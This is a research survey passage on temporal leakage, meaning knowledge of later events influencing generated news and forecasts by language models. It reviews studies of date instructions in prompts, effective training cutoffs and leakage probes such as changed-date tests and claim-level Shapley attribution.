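These articles were free of leakage but no use as a record of the year. A model trained on 20,000 of them answered 9.2% of the news questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 9.6% it answered without that training. A model of the same size reached 53.0% when trained on articles from a generator that had trained on the real news. A larger generator would have made fewer basic mistakes about the world before 2025, but it could not have supplied events it had never encountered.

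A model can also describe a later event correctly by guessing, so a correct statement is not always a leak. While preparing the test, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 4,468 questions about September 2025 without showing it any articles. It answered 39.7% correctly, although the events came after its cutoff. A model can guess, for example, that Netflix hosted a party for the 2025 Emmy Awards, because Netflix often features in such coverage. Liu and colleagues removed the questions that Gemini could answer. A researcher checking a generated corpus for leakage needs a similar baseline to avoid counting predictable events as leaks.

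### Real and invented events in one simulated market

Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues used generated news as test data. Their ordinary backtests covered four stocks from September 2024 to April 2025, dates they chose using a public list of model cutoffs. For the synthetic test they used the first half of 2023, which the tested models' training data did cover. The simulated prices formed an alternative history of the S&P 500 share index.

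In the published examples, the real and simulated histories both start with the index at 3,821.62 on 20 December 2022, then diverge. On 2 February 2023 the real index rose 1.44% after the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by the expected amount. The simulated index fell 1.62% that day, the third of an invented cyberattack on payment systems. Later stories report an invented Supreme Court ruling on AI licences.

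Some real events appear in this history at the wrong time. An item dated 9 March 2023 mentions the collapse of Credit Suisse "earlier this week", but the bank's actual rescue came on 19 March. The generator probably drew on what it had learned in training, which would make this generator leakage. It could also be a coincidence, since Credit Suisse had been in visible trouble for months and was an obvious choice for an invented bank failure.

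A leaked event improves the profit figure only if the simulated prices react to it as the real ones did. On 9 March the simulated index rose 0.51%. A trading model that recognises Credit Suisse may remember what happened next and expect the same in the simulated market. This could help or mislead the model, depending on how the simulated prices move, and the profit figure does not show which. A corpus with only invented names, such as NeoQA, makes such recognition less likely.

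Recall of the real index could also matter. In the published examples, the simulated index was 5% below the real one on 17 April 2023, but the two were within 0.5% by 30 May. A model that remembered the real level might have profited by buying in April. This would have mattered less by the end of the test, because an investor who held the simulated index lost $99 of an initial $1,000. Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues do not report how closely the two series moved together, which would help show whether recall mattered.

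The generator's prompt could also reveal the future. The item for 17 April says that the Federal Reserve has called an emergency meeting for the next day. If the prompt included the next day's simulated price, the story could hint at the market's direction. The study describes fitting stories to recent price changes, which suggests that the generator was given only past prices, but it doesn't name the generator or print its prompts. Each item also gives that day's closing level, so the trading model must not receive the item until the day's trade is complete.

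The results are weak evidence for or against leakage. With news alone, all seven models lost money, but six lost less than the investor who held the index. In a falling market, any trader that keeps part of its money in cash will lose less than the index. When the models also received risk estimates, two Claude models gained $53 and $45. Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to what the models had learned in training. But they report only one simulated path, and comparing it with the ordinary backtests does not isolate leakage, because the backtests used different assets and dates.

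### Generated reports for classifying political events

Leakage is a much smaller problem when the task is to classify articles. In political science, *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (Halterman, 2023) used generated news stories to train a program that detects events such as assaults. It used them partly because of copyright, and partly because real articles are expensive to label and relevant ones can be rare. If 0.5% of news stories describe police violence, a researcher has to read about 20,000 to find 100 that do.

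Halterman hand-wrote headlines about assaults, which fixed the events, and had a language model continue each one into a story. The right label depends only on whether the story describes an assault, so it makes no difference whether the model knew of a real one. That knowledge would matter if someone counted the events in generated reports and used the totals to forecast a real conflict. Halterman warns that the factual content is imaginary and "completely unsuitable for answering substantive questions on its own". He also advises researchers to attach a disclaimer to every stored text and remove it only just before training, which would help keep generated news with a plausible date out of archives of real news.

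Halterman suggests making generated text more realistic by training a classifier to tell real documents from generated ones, then keeping the generation settings that make the classifier least accurate. This method does not test whether an article fits its date. An article labeled January 2020 that describes lockdowns might pass as real if the comparison set includes news from April 2020. For a dated corpus, the real articles would have to come from the same month as the generated ones.

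### The missing comparison with a clean corpus

Researchers have rarely measured leakage in generated news directly. A search found no studies that tested the same forecasting system on both a leaky generated corpus and a matching corpus without leakage. The experiments by Liu and colleagues come close, since one generator had trained on the month's news and the other had not. However, the two models also produced their articles in different ways, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than forecasting.

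Zhang and Stadie tested forecasting with fabricated news articles. They fixed the archives, questions and articles in advance, used a model outside the tested group to write the fabrications, and compared forecasts made with different articles in the same position. This design could be adapted to measure leakage. A researcher could insert an article by a generator whose training data includes the outcome, then replace it with one on the same topic and date by a generator whose training data does not. The difference between the two forecasts would estimate the effect of the leak.

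Zhang and Stadie searched the web for real reports of each fabricated event to make sure that it had not happened. In a study of leakage, the same search could find generated events that the press reported only after the as-of date. Zhang and Stadie also found that a detector of machine-written text placed about a third of their stock articles outside its normal range for genuine news. A generator trained only on older text may well write differently from a current one, so a comparison of the two would have to separate the effect of style from the effect of knowing the outcome.

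## Experiments on telling a model to ignore what happened later

The simplest control to apply is an as-of-date instruction in the prompt, such as "Today is 1 March 2020. Use only information available today, and do not mention or hint at anything that happened later." It can be used with any commercial model because it needs no access to the weights. In experiments, such instructions make models name later events less often, but they do not make a model behave as if it had never learned of them.

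*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that predict future events, uses a typical recent prompt, which gives a past date as today's, adds that "This event has not yet occurred", and tells the model to rely on its search results and not on its training. A generator without search results cannot follow the last instruction, because it has only its training to write from. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used stricter wording in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, telling models that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that they must assume they had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed.

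Researchers have tested several variants:

| Variant | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Date only | "Assume today is 1 March 2020" |
| Explicit prohibition | "Use only information available before 1 March 2020" |
| Role | A character living at that date, such as a market analyst or a survey respondent |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A request to reason in writing before answering |
| Self-correction | A second prompt asking the model to check its answer for later information and redo it if necessary |
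| Restated cutoff | A request to begin by stating the date on which its knowledge ends |

### Company risks and household forecasts

Two studies had models write free text as if on a date in 2019, which is close to what a news generator does. In the experiment on 2019 earnings calls described earlier, Sarkar and Vafa told the model to "Consider only information up to and including the earnings call", and 6.8% of its 1,000 outputs still named COVID-19, compared with 12.2% without the instruction. The instruction reduced explicit mentions by a little under half, a difference too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

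Almost all the pandemic content named COVID-19. With the instruction in place, only 1.2% of the outputs mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak without naming COVID-19.

An ordinary news prompt might produce a different rate. Sarkar and Vafa asked for risks in 2020, and both the word "risks" and the year could lead a model to mention the pandemic. But the text of a real 2019 document may have kept the model closer to that year than a date and topic alone would. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions better.

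Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, studied whether models could stand in for households in surveys about inflation. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, forecast inflation and listed economic risks for the following year, as of June 2018 and as of June 2019. Each model gave 250 responses for each date and was told to use no later information.

Rillo reports that up to 95.6% of responses as of June 2019 contained terms related to COVID-19. This figure overstates the leak because it counts Qwen's reasoning text as well as its answers, and because the list of terms includes "supply chain". The same count for June 2018 was already 79.6%, so most of these mentions probably had nothing to do with the pandemic. The rise between those dates could also reflect the US-China trade war, which had escalated by mid-2019. Llama's rate on the same list fell from 40.8% to 24.4%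 between those dates.

With only "COVID-19" and "pandemic" as search terms, the rate for June 2019 was 0.4% (one response in 250) in Qwen's final answers and 11.6% when Rillo included the reasoning. Someone building a news corpus would normally keep the article and discard the reasoning, so the lower figure is the better guide to explicit leaks.

The reasoning still shows how a model follows the instruction. In one of Rillo's examples, a smaller Qwen3 model played a 45-year-old analyst in June 2010 and was asked whether Donald Trump had been elected president. It noted in its reasoning that Trump was elected in 2016, compared this with the survey date, and answered "no". The answer was right for 2010, but the model used its knowledge of 2016 to reach it. A generator's denials of later events are therefore weak evidence that those events won't influence its articles.

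### Share prices, event dates and lists of papers

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, measured the effect of date instructions on a wider range of tasks, some of them factual recall and some of them lists of statements. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. The four tasks were:

- predicting the share prices of seven large US technology companies a year ahead (1,757 questions)
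- giving the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, that happened after the as-of date (304 events)
- listing five facts about a Wikipedia topic that were known before a given year
- listing notable computer science papers from a given year, as of a date within that year

A price prediction counted as a leak if it differed from the real price by less than 3% of the share's price on the as-of date. For the first two tasks, they counted only answers that the model could recall when asked without any restriction, since a model cannot leak what it has not learned. The table gives the leakage rate in percent, before and after they added an explicit instruction not to use later information.

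| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Event one week after the as-of date | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event one month after | 34.0 → 9.5 | 34.8 → 5.3 | 96.6 → 94.4 |
| Event one year after | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
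| Notable papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

The instruction worked well for share prices and, with two of the three models, for event dates. However, GPT-4o's low leak rate on share prices came with much worse predictions. Their average distance from human analysts' predictions rose from about $72 to $491, more than most of these shares were worth. Wild guesses are rarely close enough to the real price to count as leaks, but they are not what an informed person would have predicted at the time. Gemini's predictions stayed about as close to the analysts' as before, so its improvement is more convincing.

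Leakage of event dates was highest when the event came only a week after the as-of date. This matters for generated news because articles are often most useful for forecasting the following days or weeks. For example, if a generator is asked for an article dated 3 March 2023 about a bank that failed on 10 March, the gap is the one week at which the instruction worked least well.

The instruction made almost no difference or increased leakage in the two list-writing tasks, which are more like news writing. Both measures have weaknesses. The Wikipedia test counted a fact as leaked if it was missing from the page at the cutoff but present in the latest version, although editors often add facts that were already known. The paper test told the model to pretend it was partway through a year and asked for that whole year's notable papers, which encourages it to include later ones. If the rate counts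 lists with at least one late paper, as the benchmark's general definition does, it can easily be high. With a cutoff of 1 July, about 97% of five-paper lists drawn at random from papers spread evenly over the year would include a late one.

Even so, after an explicit prohibition was added, the rate went up for two of the models, when it should have gone down. This result supports the earlier concern that hindsight may influence which stories a generator chooses, because papers become notable partly through what happens after publication.

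Asking the models to check and redo their answers helped more. It reduced Gemini's leakage to 20.0% on events a week away and to 38.5% on the paper lists, the lowest rate on those lists for any model and prompt. It did not help on Wikipedia facts. Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results. With it, GPT-4o leaked in 5.4% of share-price cases and Claude in 79.7%.

### Exact figures under a false cutoff

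In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how accurately a model recalls the kind of data that a date instruction has to suppress. They tested a version of GPT-4o with a training cutoff of October 2023. Asked for the US unemployment rate in each of 406 months, it was wrong by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Its figures for the daily close of the S&P 500 were off by an average of 0.61% for dates before the cutoff and 16.7% for dates after it.

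Given about nine Wall Street Journal front-page headlines from a single day, the model also named the right month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For headlines published after its training ended, these figures fell to 21% and 8%. The test involved reading news rather than writing it, but the results suggest that the model had stored close links between the subjects of news stories and their dates. Such links could help a generator stay within its period, or lead it to choose stories because of what happened later.

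Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in December 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. They put the instruction in the system message (where developers put standing instructions), in the user message with the question, or in both. The table covers the quarters after that cutoff, from 2011 onward. The last column shows how often the model's answer and actual growth were both above or both below 2.5%.

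| Position of the instruction | Answers | Refusals | Correct side of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| User message only | 18 | 32 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69% |

The instruction had almost no effect when it appeared only in the system message. The average error was 0.05 percentage points, smaller than for the years the model was allowed to recall. When the instruction was in the user message, the model mostly refused to answer. The accuracy of the remaining answers is uncertain, because there were so few and the model's refusals determined which questions they covered. For comparison, GPT-4o was right on two of the five quarters that actually came after its training.

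Refusing to answer a question about an unknown growth rate is reasonable, but it produces no article. If a developer pushes the generator to write anyway, it may make up a figure or choose one that contradicts what it has memorised. Lopez-Lira and colleagues question how seriously to take a model's answers when it is simulating ignorance of something it has memorised.

A date instruction also cannot recover an original figure that a model has stored only as a blend with later figures. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models recall some recent economic statistics precisely and older ones less well. The models commonly blended the first published figure with later revisions, or figures for earlier periods with those for later ones.

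### When the text does not name the event

Gao and colleagues tested whether later knowledge influences a model's answers in ways that a search for forbidden words would miss. One of their questions asks in which year the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cutoff of 2018. The right answer is 2020, because the organisers postponed the games to 2021 only when the pandemic came. An answer of "2021" therefore depends on later knowledge, even if it contains no words about the pandemic for a search to find.

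The test had 689 questions about consequences, 675 about facts that had changed, and 303 about words that had acquired new meanings. On average, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B changed their answers as instructed on 82.5% of the questions about facts and about 70% of those about words, but on only 19.2% of those about consequences. The instruction worked best where the question itself pointed to the later information.

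The exact rate on consequences is uncertain. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused one of the prompts and the same questions, and found that GPT-4o changed its answer 56.7% of the time, compared with the 14.4% Gao and colleagues had found. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without the instruction, which may explain part of the difference. With the plain instruction, all three of their models still did worse on consequences than on facts.

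Models trained to reason did much better in the original test. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 70% to 72% of the questions about consequences, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%. But a model can answer correctly while still using what it knows about later events. It can recall that the pandemic delayed the games, subtract the delay and answer "2020", much as Rillo's simulated analyst used 2016 to answer a question about 2010. This approach works when one identifiable event changed one fact. It works less well for an article about shipping or video calls, where knowledge of the later event affects which details seem worth including and there is no single fact to reverse.

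### Models told to forget and models that never knew

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts by models told to forget the outcome with forecasts by models that had never learned it. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the nine training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They prompted every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

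Li and colleagues argue that if the instruction made models forecast as though the outcomes were absent from their training data, they should do equally well on both groups. Instead, their Brier scores were better on the older questions, by 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason. The instruction closed 48% of the gap that existed without it. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for political ones, possibly because elections and wars receive far more coverage and models memorize them better. A corpus of political news may therefore need stronger controls than one about company results.

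Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would show some gap, because distant events are usually harder to forecast. The older questions all resolved within about 15 months of January 2023, and the newer ones resolved at least two years after it. Li and colleagues report that human forecasters found the two groups almost equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But the forecasters could read current news, so their scores do not measure how difficult the questions would be for someone whose knowledge stopped in January 2023.

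Comparing two models on the same questions gives better evidence. GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's is around the end of that year. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage therefore appeared only where its training data probably included the outcomes. The comparison covers only two models and one quarter, but it fits a broader pattern in which each model's scores became sharply worse at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

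Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning by models trained to reason and in 98.2% of the reasoning by other models. People who checked a sample of 36 agreed with 94% of its judgements. The models trained to reason referred to later events slightly less often but had the larger gap in their scores, so the absence of later facts from a text was not evidence that they had no influence on it.

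Some leaks were still explicit. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that came after its supposed cutoff. In other cases, the text doesn't show whether the model used later knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that lasting ceasefires are rare, started from a rough estimate of 10% to 20%, and then gave a 4% chance of one between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. There was no ceasefire, and the low estimate could have come from careful forecasting or from the model recalling the outcome and writing a justification for it.

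Sarkar and Vafa had earlier found what looked like the same hidden influence in election forecasts. They told Llama 2-70B to pick the winners of US House of Representatives races using only information from before election day. In races decided by between 0.5% and 2% of the vote, which researchers often treat as unpredictable, it was right 70% to 80% of the time. This test is harder to interpret than the one with earnings calls. The biographies in the prompts came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics whose pages change after elections, so some may have contained the result. They also used a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

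Inflation forecasts show a similar drop in accuracy when the answer cannot be in the model's training data. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation before the figures existed. These were mostly inaccurate and out of date, even though forecasts made for past dates with the help of prompts were about as good as those from standard methods.

All these studies measure reader leakage. The mechanism should be the same in a generator, since the instruction leaves the weights unchanged in both cases, but the size of the effect may differ. A forecasting question is directly about the outcome, while many articles about the same month are on unrelated subjects. The influence of later events is also harder to detect in an article, because a choice of topic or tone can't be scored against what happened the way a probability can.

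### Better wording and further training

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that small changes in wording affect how much a model leaks. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that models respond to the phrasing and do not check each fact against the date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' results suggest that putting the instruction first is not enough, since a system message also comes before the question. A researcher prompting a model to generate news should probably put an explicit prohibition in the user message, before the request for an article.

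Asai and colleagues improved on the plain instruction by having the model state its cutoff in one short sentence before answering. On questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 64.6%, and to 66.4% when the model also listed relevant facts with their years. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because thinking at length about a subject brings up what happened later. Generators that plan an article at length before writing it could have the same problem.

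They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The model correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both additions. Since "no" was always the right answer, a prompt that merely made the model answer "no" more often would also have scored better. The question also names the event to be ignored, whereas a news generator has to detect without that help when it is about to write something from after the cutoff.

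The amount of leakage that remains after a date instruction also depends on the subject. In *TEMPO* (2026), two models that ranked stocks with a date hint in the prompt had leakage rates of 5.4% and 12.7%, partly because they quoted later closing prices. When models predicted the outcomes of legal cases, leakage was between 0.1% and 4.0% with every method tested. Legal reasoning relies on precedents that existed before the decision, so a model is less likely to mention anything later. These rates measure only what the models cited, so a model could still have remembered how a case ended.

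Further training can do more than a prompt. *TEMPO* trained models to work within a date limit and reduced leakage in stock ranking to about 2.5%. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether answers respected a cutoff and explain why, then trained two smaller Qwen models on these critiques. Average leakage fell by 42 percentage points in one and 38 in the other. But training requires access to the weights, and the main advantage of a prompt is that it does not. Training also teaches a model to recognise facts from after the cutoff without removing them from the model, and Ding and colleagues did not train their models on critiques of tone or choice of subject.

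### Using a date instruction for generated news

A date instruction is still useful. Without one, a generator may write about 2020 from the viewpoint of the present, naming the wrong officeholders and referring openly to later events. The instruction removes many of these errors with no extra work, and having the model check its own article in a second pass may remove more. This may be enough for a corpus that only has to look like news from a certain month, such as one used to test whether a system can extract names and dates.

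Telling a model to ignore later events can make leakage harder to notice in a corpus meant to test forecasting. The instruction mainly removes explicit mentions, which are the easiest leaks to find by searching. The total information about later events in the corpus may therefore fall by much less than the number of mentions. Zhang and colleagues' claim-by-claim check also covers only what the text states. Other probes, such as the one in *Fake Date Tests* (2026) for macroeconomic forecasts, test a model's behaviour instead.

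Some forecasting benchmarks no longer rely on instructions to deal with outcomes a model may have learned. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes a question for any model whose stated cutoff comes after the question's estimated opening date, because the training data may already include information about the outcome. If the same rule applied to the news generator, it would rule out a current model for most past dates. To generate news about 2005, a researcher would need a model such as ChronoGPT-Instruct, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). Its 1999 version was trained only on text available up to that year.

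## Probes that measure how much of the outcome a model or a corpus holds

Leakage probes try to measure when a model's knowledge really ends, which a researcher must know to rule out a generator by its training cutoff, and how much leakage remains after a date instruction. Nearly all of them test models that answer questions or forecast. Asking a generator the same questions shows what it could leak, but measuring what leaked into the articles takes a separate test.

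### Where a model's knowledge ends

One way to find a model's effective cutoff is to quiz it on dated news and see when its accuracy drops. Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, without giving it any articles, on weekly multiple-choice news quizzes from RealTimeQA, a dataset they extended to cover June 2022 to September 2024. The model's accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. On the newest quizzes it still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the four options.

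*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) is a larger quiz built for this purpose. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers selected by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. The same language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm searches the scores, in date order, for points where the average shifts.

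| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 update) | None found | September 2023, July 2024 |

The DeepSeek result supports an assumption in *Time-R1*, which had DeepSeek-V3 write news for the months after July 2024 without testing the model's cutoff. The support is limited because the model refused 93% of the questions about later events. The prompt told models not to speculate, and a developer may also have trained a model to decline questions about recent dates, so a quiz can miss knowledge that would show up in an article.

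The first drop in score is a poor guide to leakage. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, so it still held much information about the middle period. GPT-4 Turbo may likewise have held some information about the months after March 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the separate drops reflect different phases of training. But at least 13 of their 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop in February 2023, which suggests a shared cause, such as the question set or the web text available to every developer.

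A second method measures how well a model predicts dated text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to each successive word. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023, averaged a model's perplexity for each month, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They also used 500 *New York Times* articles a month up to July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, perplexity on these articles rose in early 2020, when the dataset's web text ends.

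The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to old pages in new web crawls and to near-duplicates that developers had failed to remove. For researchers concerned about leakage, the 2023 date is the relevant one because the models did train on that text, although the 2019 date matters more to users who want current answers. The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services do not provide.

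*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended the Wikipedia measurement to five more models. It also tested two small open models on 18 facts that change regularly, with each question worded in three ways, and the answers did not all correspond to the same year. A generator can therefore be out of date on one subject and leak on another.

A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. DeepSeek's public summary of its training data gives a cutoff of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but *Re-Search* (2026) cites an audit of the model's behaviour that puts the effective cutoff in July. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit that needs only a model's answers, places the cutoff at June 2025 for GPT-5.5 and October 2025 for Claude Sonnet 5. For a dated news corpus, the safest cutoff to assume is the latest date that any source or test supports, plus a margin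 of some months. If the model has open weights, its cutoff cannot be later than the release date of the exact version used.

### Asking for the outcome with only a name and a date

A cutoff does not show which outcomes a model remembers. Gao, Jiang and Yan measure this for individual share prices in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the closing price went up or down that day. The permitted answers are "up", "down" and "unknown". Before the model produces a word, they read off the probability of each answer and calculate

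Lookahead Propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it abstains. The prompt contains no news, so any real knowledge of the direction must come from training.

They then had the model read 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and judge whether each was good, neutral or bad for the share price, coded as 1, 0 and −1. Their regression asks whether these judgements predict the next day's return better where recall is stronger:

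r = α + λ + φF + ηK + δ(F × K) + u

Here r is the return in percent, F is the judgement, K is the Lookahead Propensity for the day of the return, α and λ adjust for the company and the date, and u is the error. If δ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where the model recalls more.

The estimate of δ was 0.162 (t = 3.64), which is unlikely to be chance. A judgement one step higher predicted a return 0.141 percentage points higher where the model recalled nothing, and 0.303 points higher where it was certain of the direction. Recall also predicted returns without any headline, but only in the half of the sample with the higher Lookahead Propensity.

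The measure's average peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, the year after the model's stated cutoff, none of the 7,806 queries produced a value above 0.0001. Training to abstain may explain part of this drop, since the same model refused to answer 96% of the *LLMLagBench* questions about events after September 2023.

The interaction δ was no longer significant in 2024, but that adds little evidence, because a measure that is almost always zero cannot explain differences between forecasts. The judgements predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the earlier years, even though the model could not have remembered the outcomes. Comparing scores before and after a cutoff can therefore mislead unless the comparison adjusts for differences between the periods.

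The probe has other gaps:

- It measures commitment, so a confident wrong answer counts as recall.
- It shows whether remembered outcomes affect the forecasts, but not by how much.
- It can miss a model that has forgotten the price change but absorbed the mood of later coverage. The regression would count the benefit as ordinary skill.

The recall question is easy to put to a generator, but the regression must change because it compares the forecasting model with its own memory. To test a corpus, K should measure what the generator recalls, and F should come from a separate reader of the articles.

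### Changing the date and keeping the figures

*Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia, tests for leakage without asking the model what happened. The model receives the current US interest rate, inflation and growth, and forecasts one of them a year ahead. One version of the prompt gives the figures their real date, such as May 2005, and the other gives the same figures a date in February 2030. If the model uses only the figures and general economics, the two sets of forecasts should be similar.

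The first test allows no knowledge of anything after the point three years before the real date. The second allows knowledge up to the real date. Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed both tests on all three variables, and the gaps were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

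The figures for November 2008 show why the comparison is useful. Growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given the real date, DeepSeek-V3.1 concluded that a recession was beginning or already under way. Its argument looked sound and often didn't mention any event of the time. When the date was changed to 2030, the model treated the same figures mainly as a warning about inflation.

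A failure does not prove that the model used information from after the forecast date. A forecaster in November 2008 already knew about the banking crisis, so a gloomy forecast needed no hindsight. Because the first test forbids using that knowledge, a model can fail it by ignoring the instruction, even if it uses only what was public at the time. The second test allows that knowledge but cannot distinguish its use from hindsight. The clearest case of hindsight was in Qwen3's explanation of a forecast from August 2008, which cited the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

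Changing the date can also affect a model for reasons other than leakage. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by varying the date up to 2035 while allowing knowledge up to August 2025. Most forecasts changed much less than in the main tests, but some of Qwen3's varied with the season. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found a stronger effect in a small Llama model on tests unrelated to dates. Setting the date in its system prompt to 1941 lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 16.7 percentage points. Large drops like this came with many refusals or remarks about the date, so a changed-date test should count refusals separately.

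Passing would not clear a model either, since it could use later knowledge in both versions and arrive at the same forecasts.

A researcher could give a generator the same figures under two different dates and compare the tone of the resulting news articles. The most informative dates would be those just before an unexpected turn, when the public record was still calm. If articles about February 2020 sound more worried than articles about the same figures in 2030, contemporary reporting is a less likely explanation than it would be for November 2008, when reporting was already worried.

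### What a model can work out from undated inputs

In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing dates from the articles prevents a model from using its memory. Their forecasting system uses gpt-6-luna to simulate how households respond to economic data and front-page news, then estimates an index of US consumer confidence from the responses. When given dates, the model could reproduce past values of the index with a typical error of 0.09 points, so the researchers removed all dates and index values from its inputs.

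They then gave the model the prices, interest rates and headlines for each of 147 months, without dates, and asked it to identify the month. Its answer was exactly right in 81% of queries and within one month for 99% of the months. When they asked for the index itself, its answers were off by an average of 2.2 points.

Lin and colleagues argue that their system nevertheless did not rely on this knowledge. A forecast copied from memory should repeat the errors of that memory, so they tested whether forecasts moved with the model's recall errors. Copying would give a positive coefficient, but they found −0.13 with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval reaches about 0.11, which rules out heavy copying but not slight copying. The test also covers only memory of the index, and a model could use what it remembers about the months that followed without recalling the index.

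The second test compared the system with a forecast that the index would not change. In the 80 months when the model misjudged the index by more than one point, the system reduced the typical error from 4.73 to 3.85. In the other 67 months it made almost no difference. If the system relied on recall, it should have helped most in those 67 months. However, those months were also quieter. Of the 67, 35 were among the third of months with the smallest changes, when a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Among the third with the largest changes, the system still reduced the error by 1.63 points in the months the model misjudged and by only 0.17 in the others. This is reasonable evidence that the system was not simply recalling the index.

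The audit tested a forecaster reading real news, so it concerns reader leakage. A generated corpus without dates would give a recent reader many of the same clues, as long as the articles describe real conditions. The audit could also help to check a generator. A researcher could remove the datelines from real and generated articles for January 2020, then have a model that knows the period date them. If the model places the generated articles in March or April more often than the real ones, the generator has probably drawn on later events.

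### Dating each claim and weighing its influence

Zhang and colleagues' method, Shapley-DCLR, splits a forecaster's written reasoning into individual claims and sorts them into nine categories. Claims in some categories, such as timeless facts, need no further check. For the rest, the method searches for the earliest date on which the public could have known the claim. It treats a vague date as the latest date possible, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.

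The method then estimates how much each claim affected the forecast. It shows the model different subsets of the claims, has it forecast again, and records how the forecast score changes when a claim joins a subset. The average change over every order in which the claims could appear is the claim's Shapley value, φ. Fifteen claims have 32,768 subsets, so in practice the method runs only a sample. The final measure is

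leaked share = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public only after the as-of date and 0 otherwise. Suppose three claims have Shapley values of 0.10, −0.02 and 0.08, and only the third is leaked. The leaked share is then 0.08 / 0.20, or 40%, although just one claim in three is leaked.

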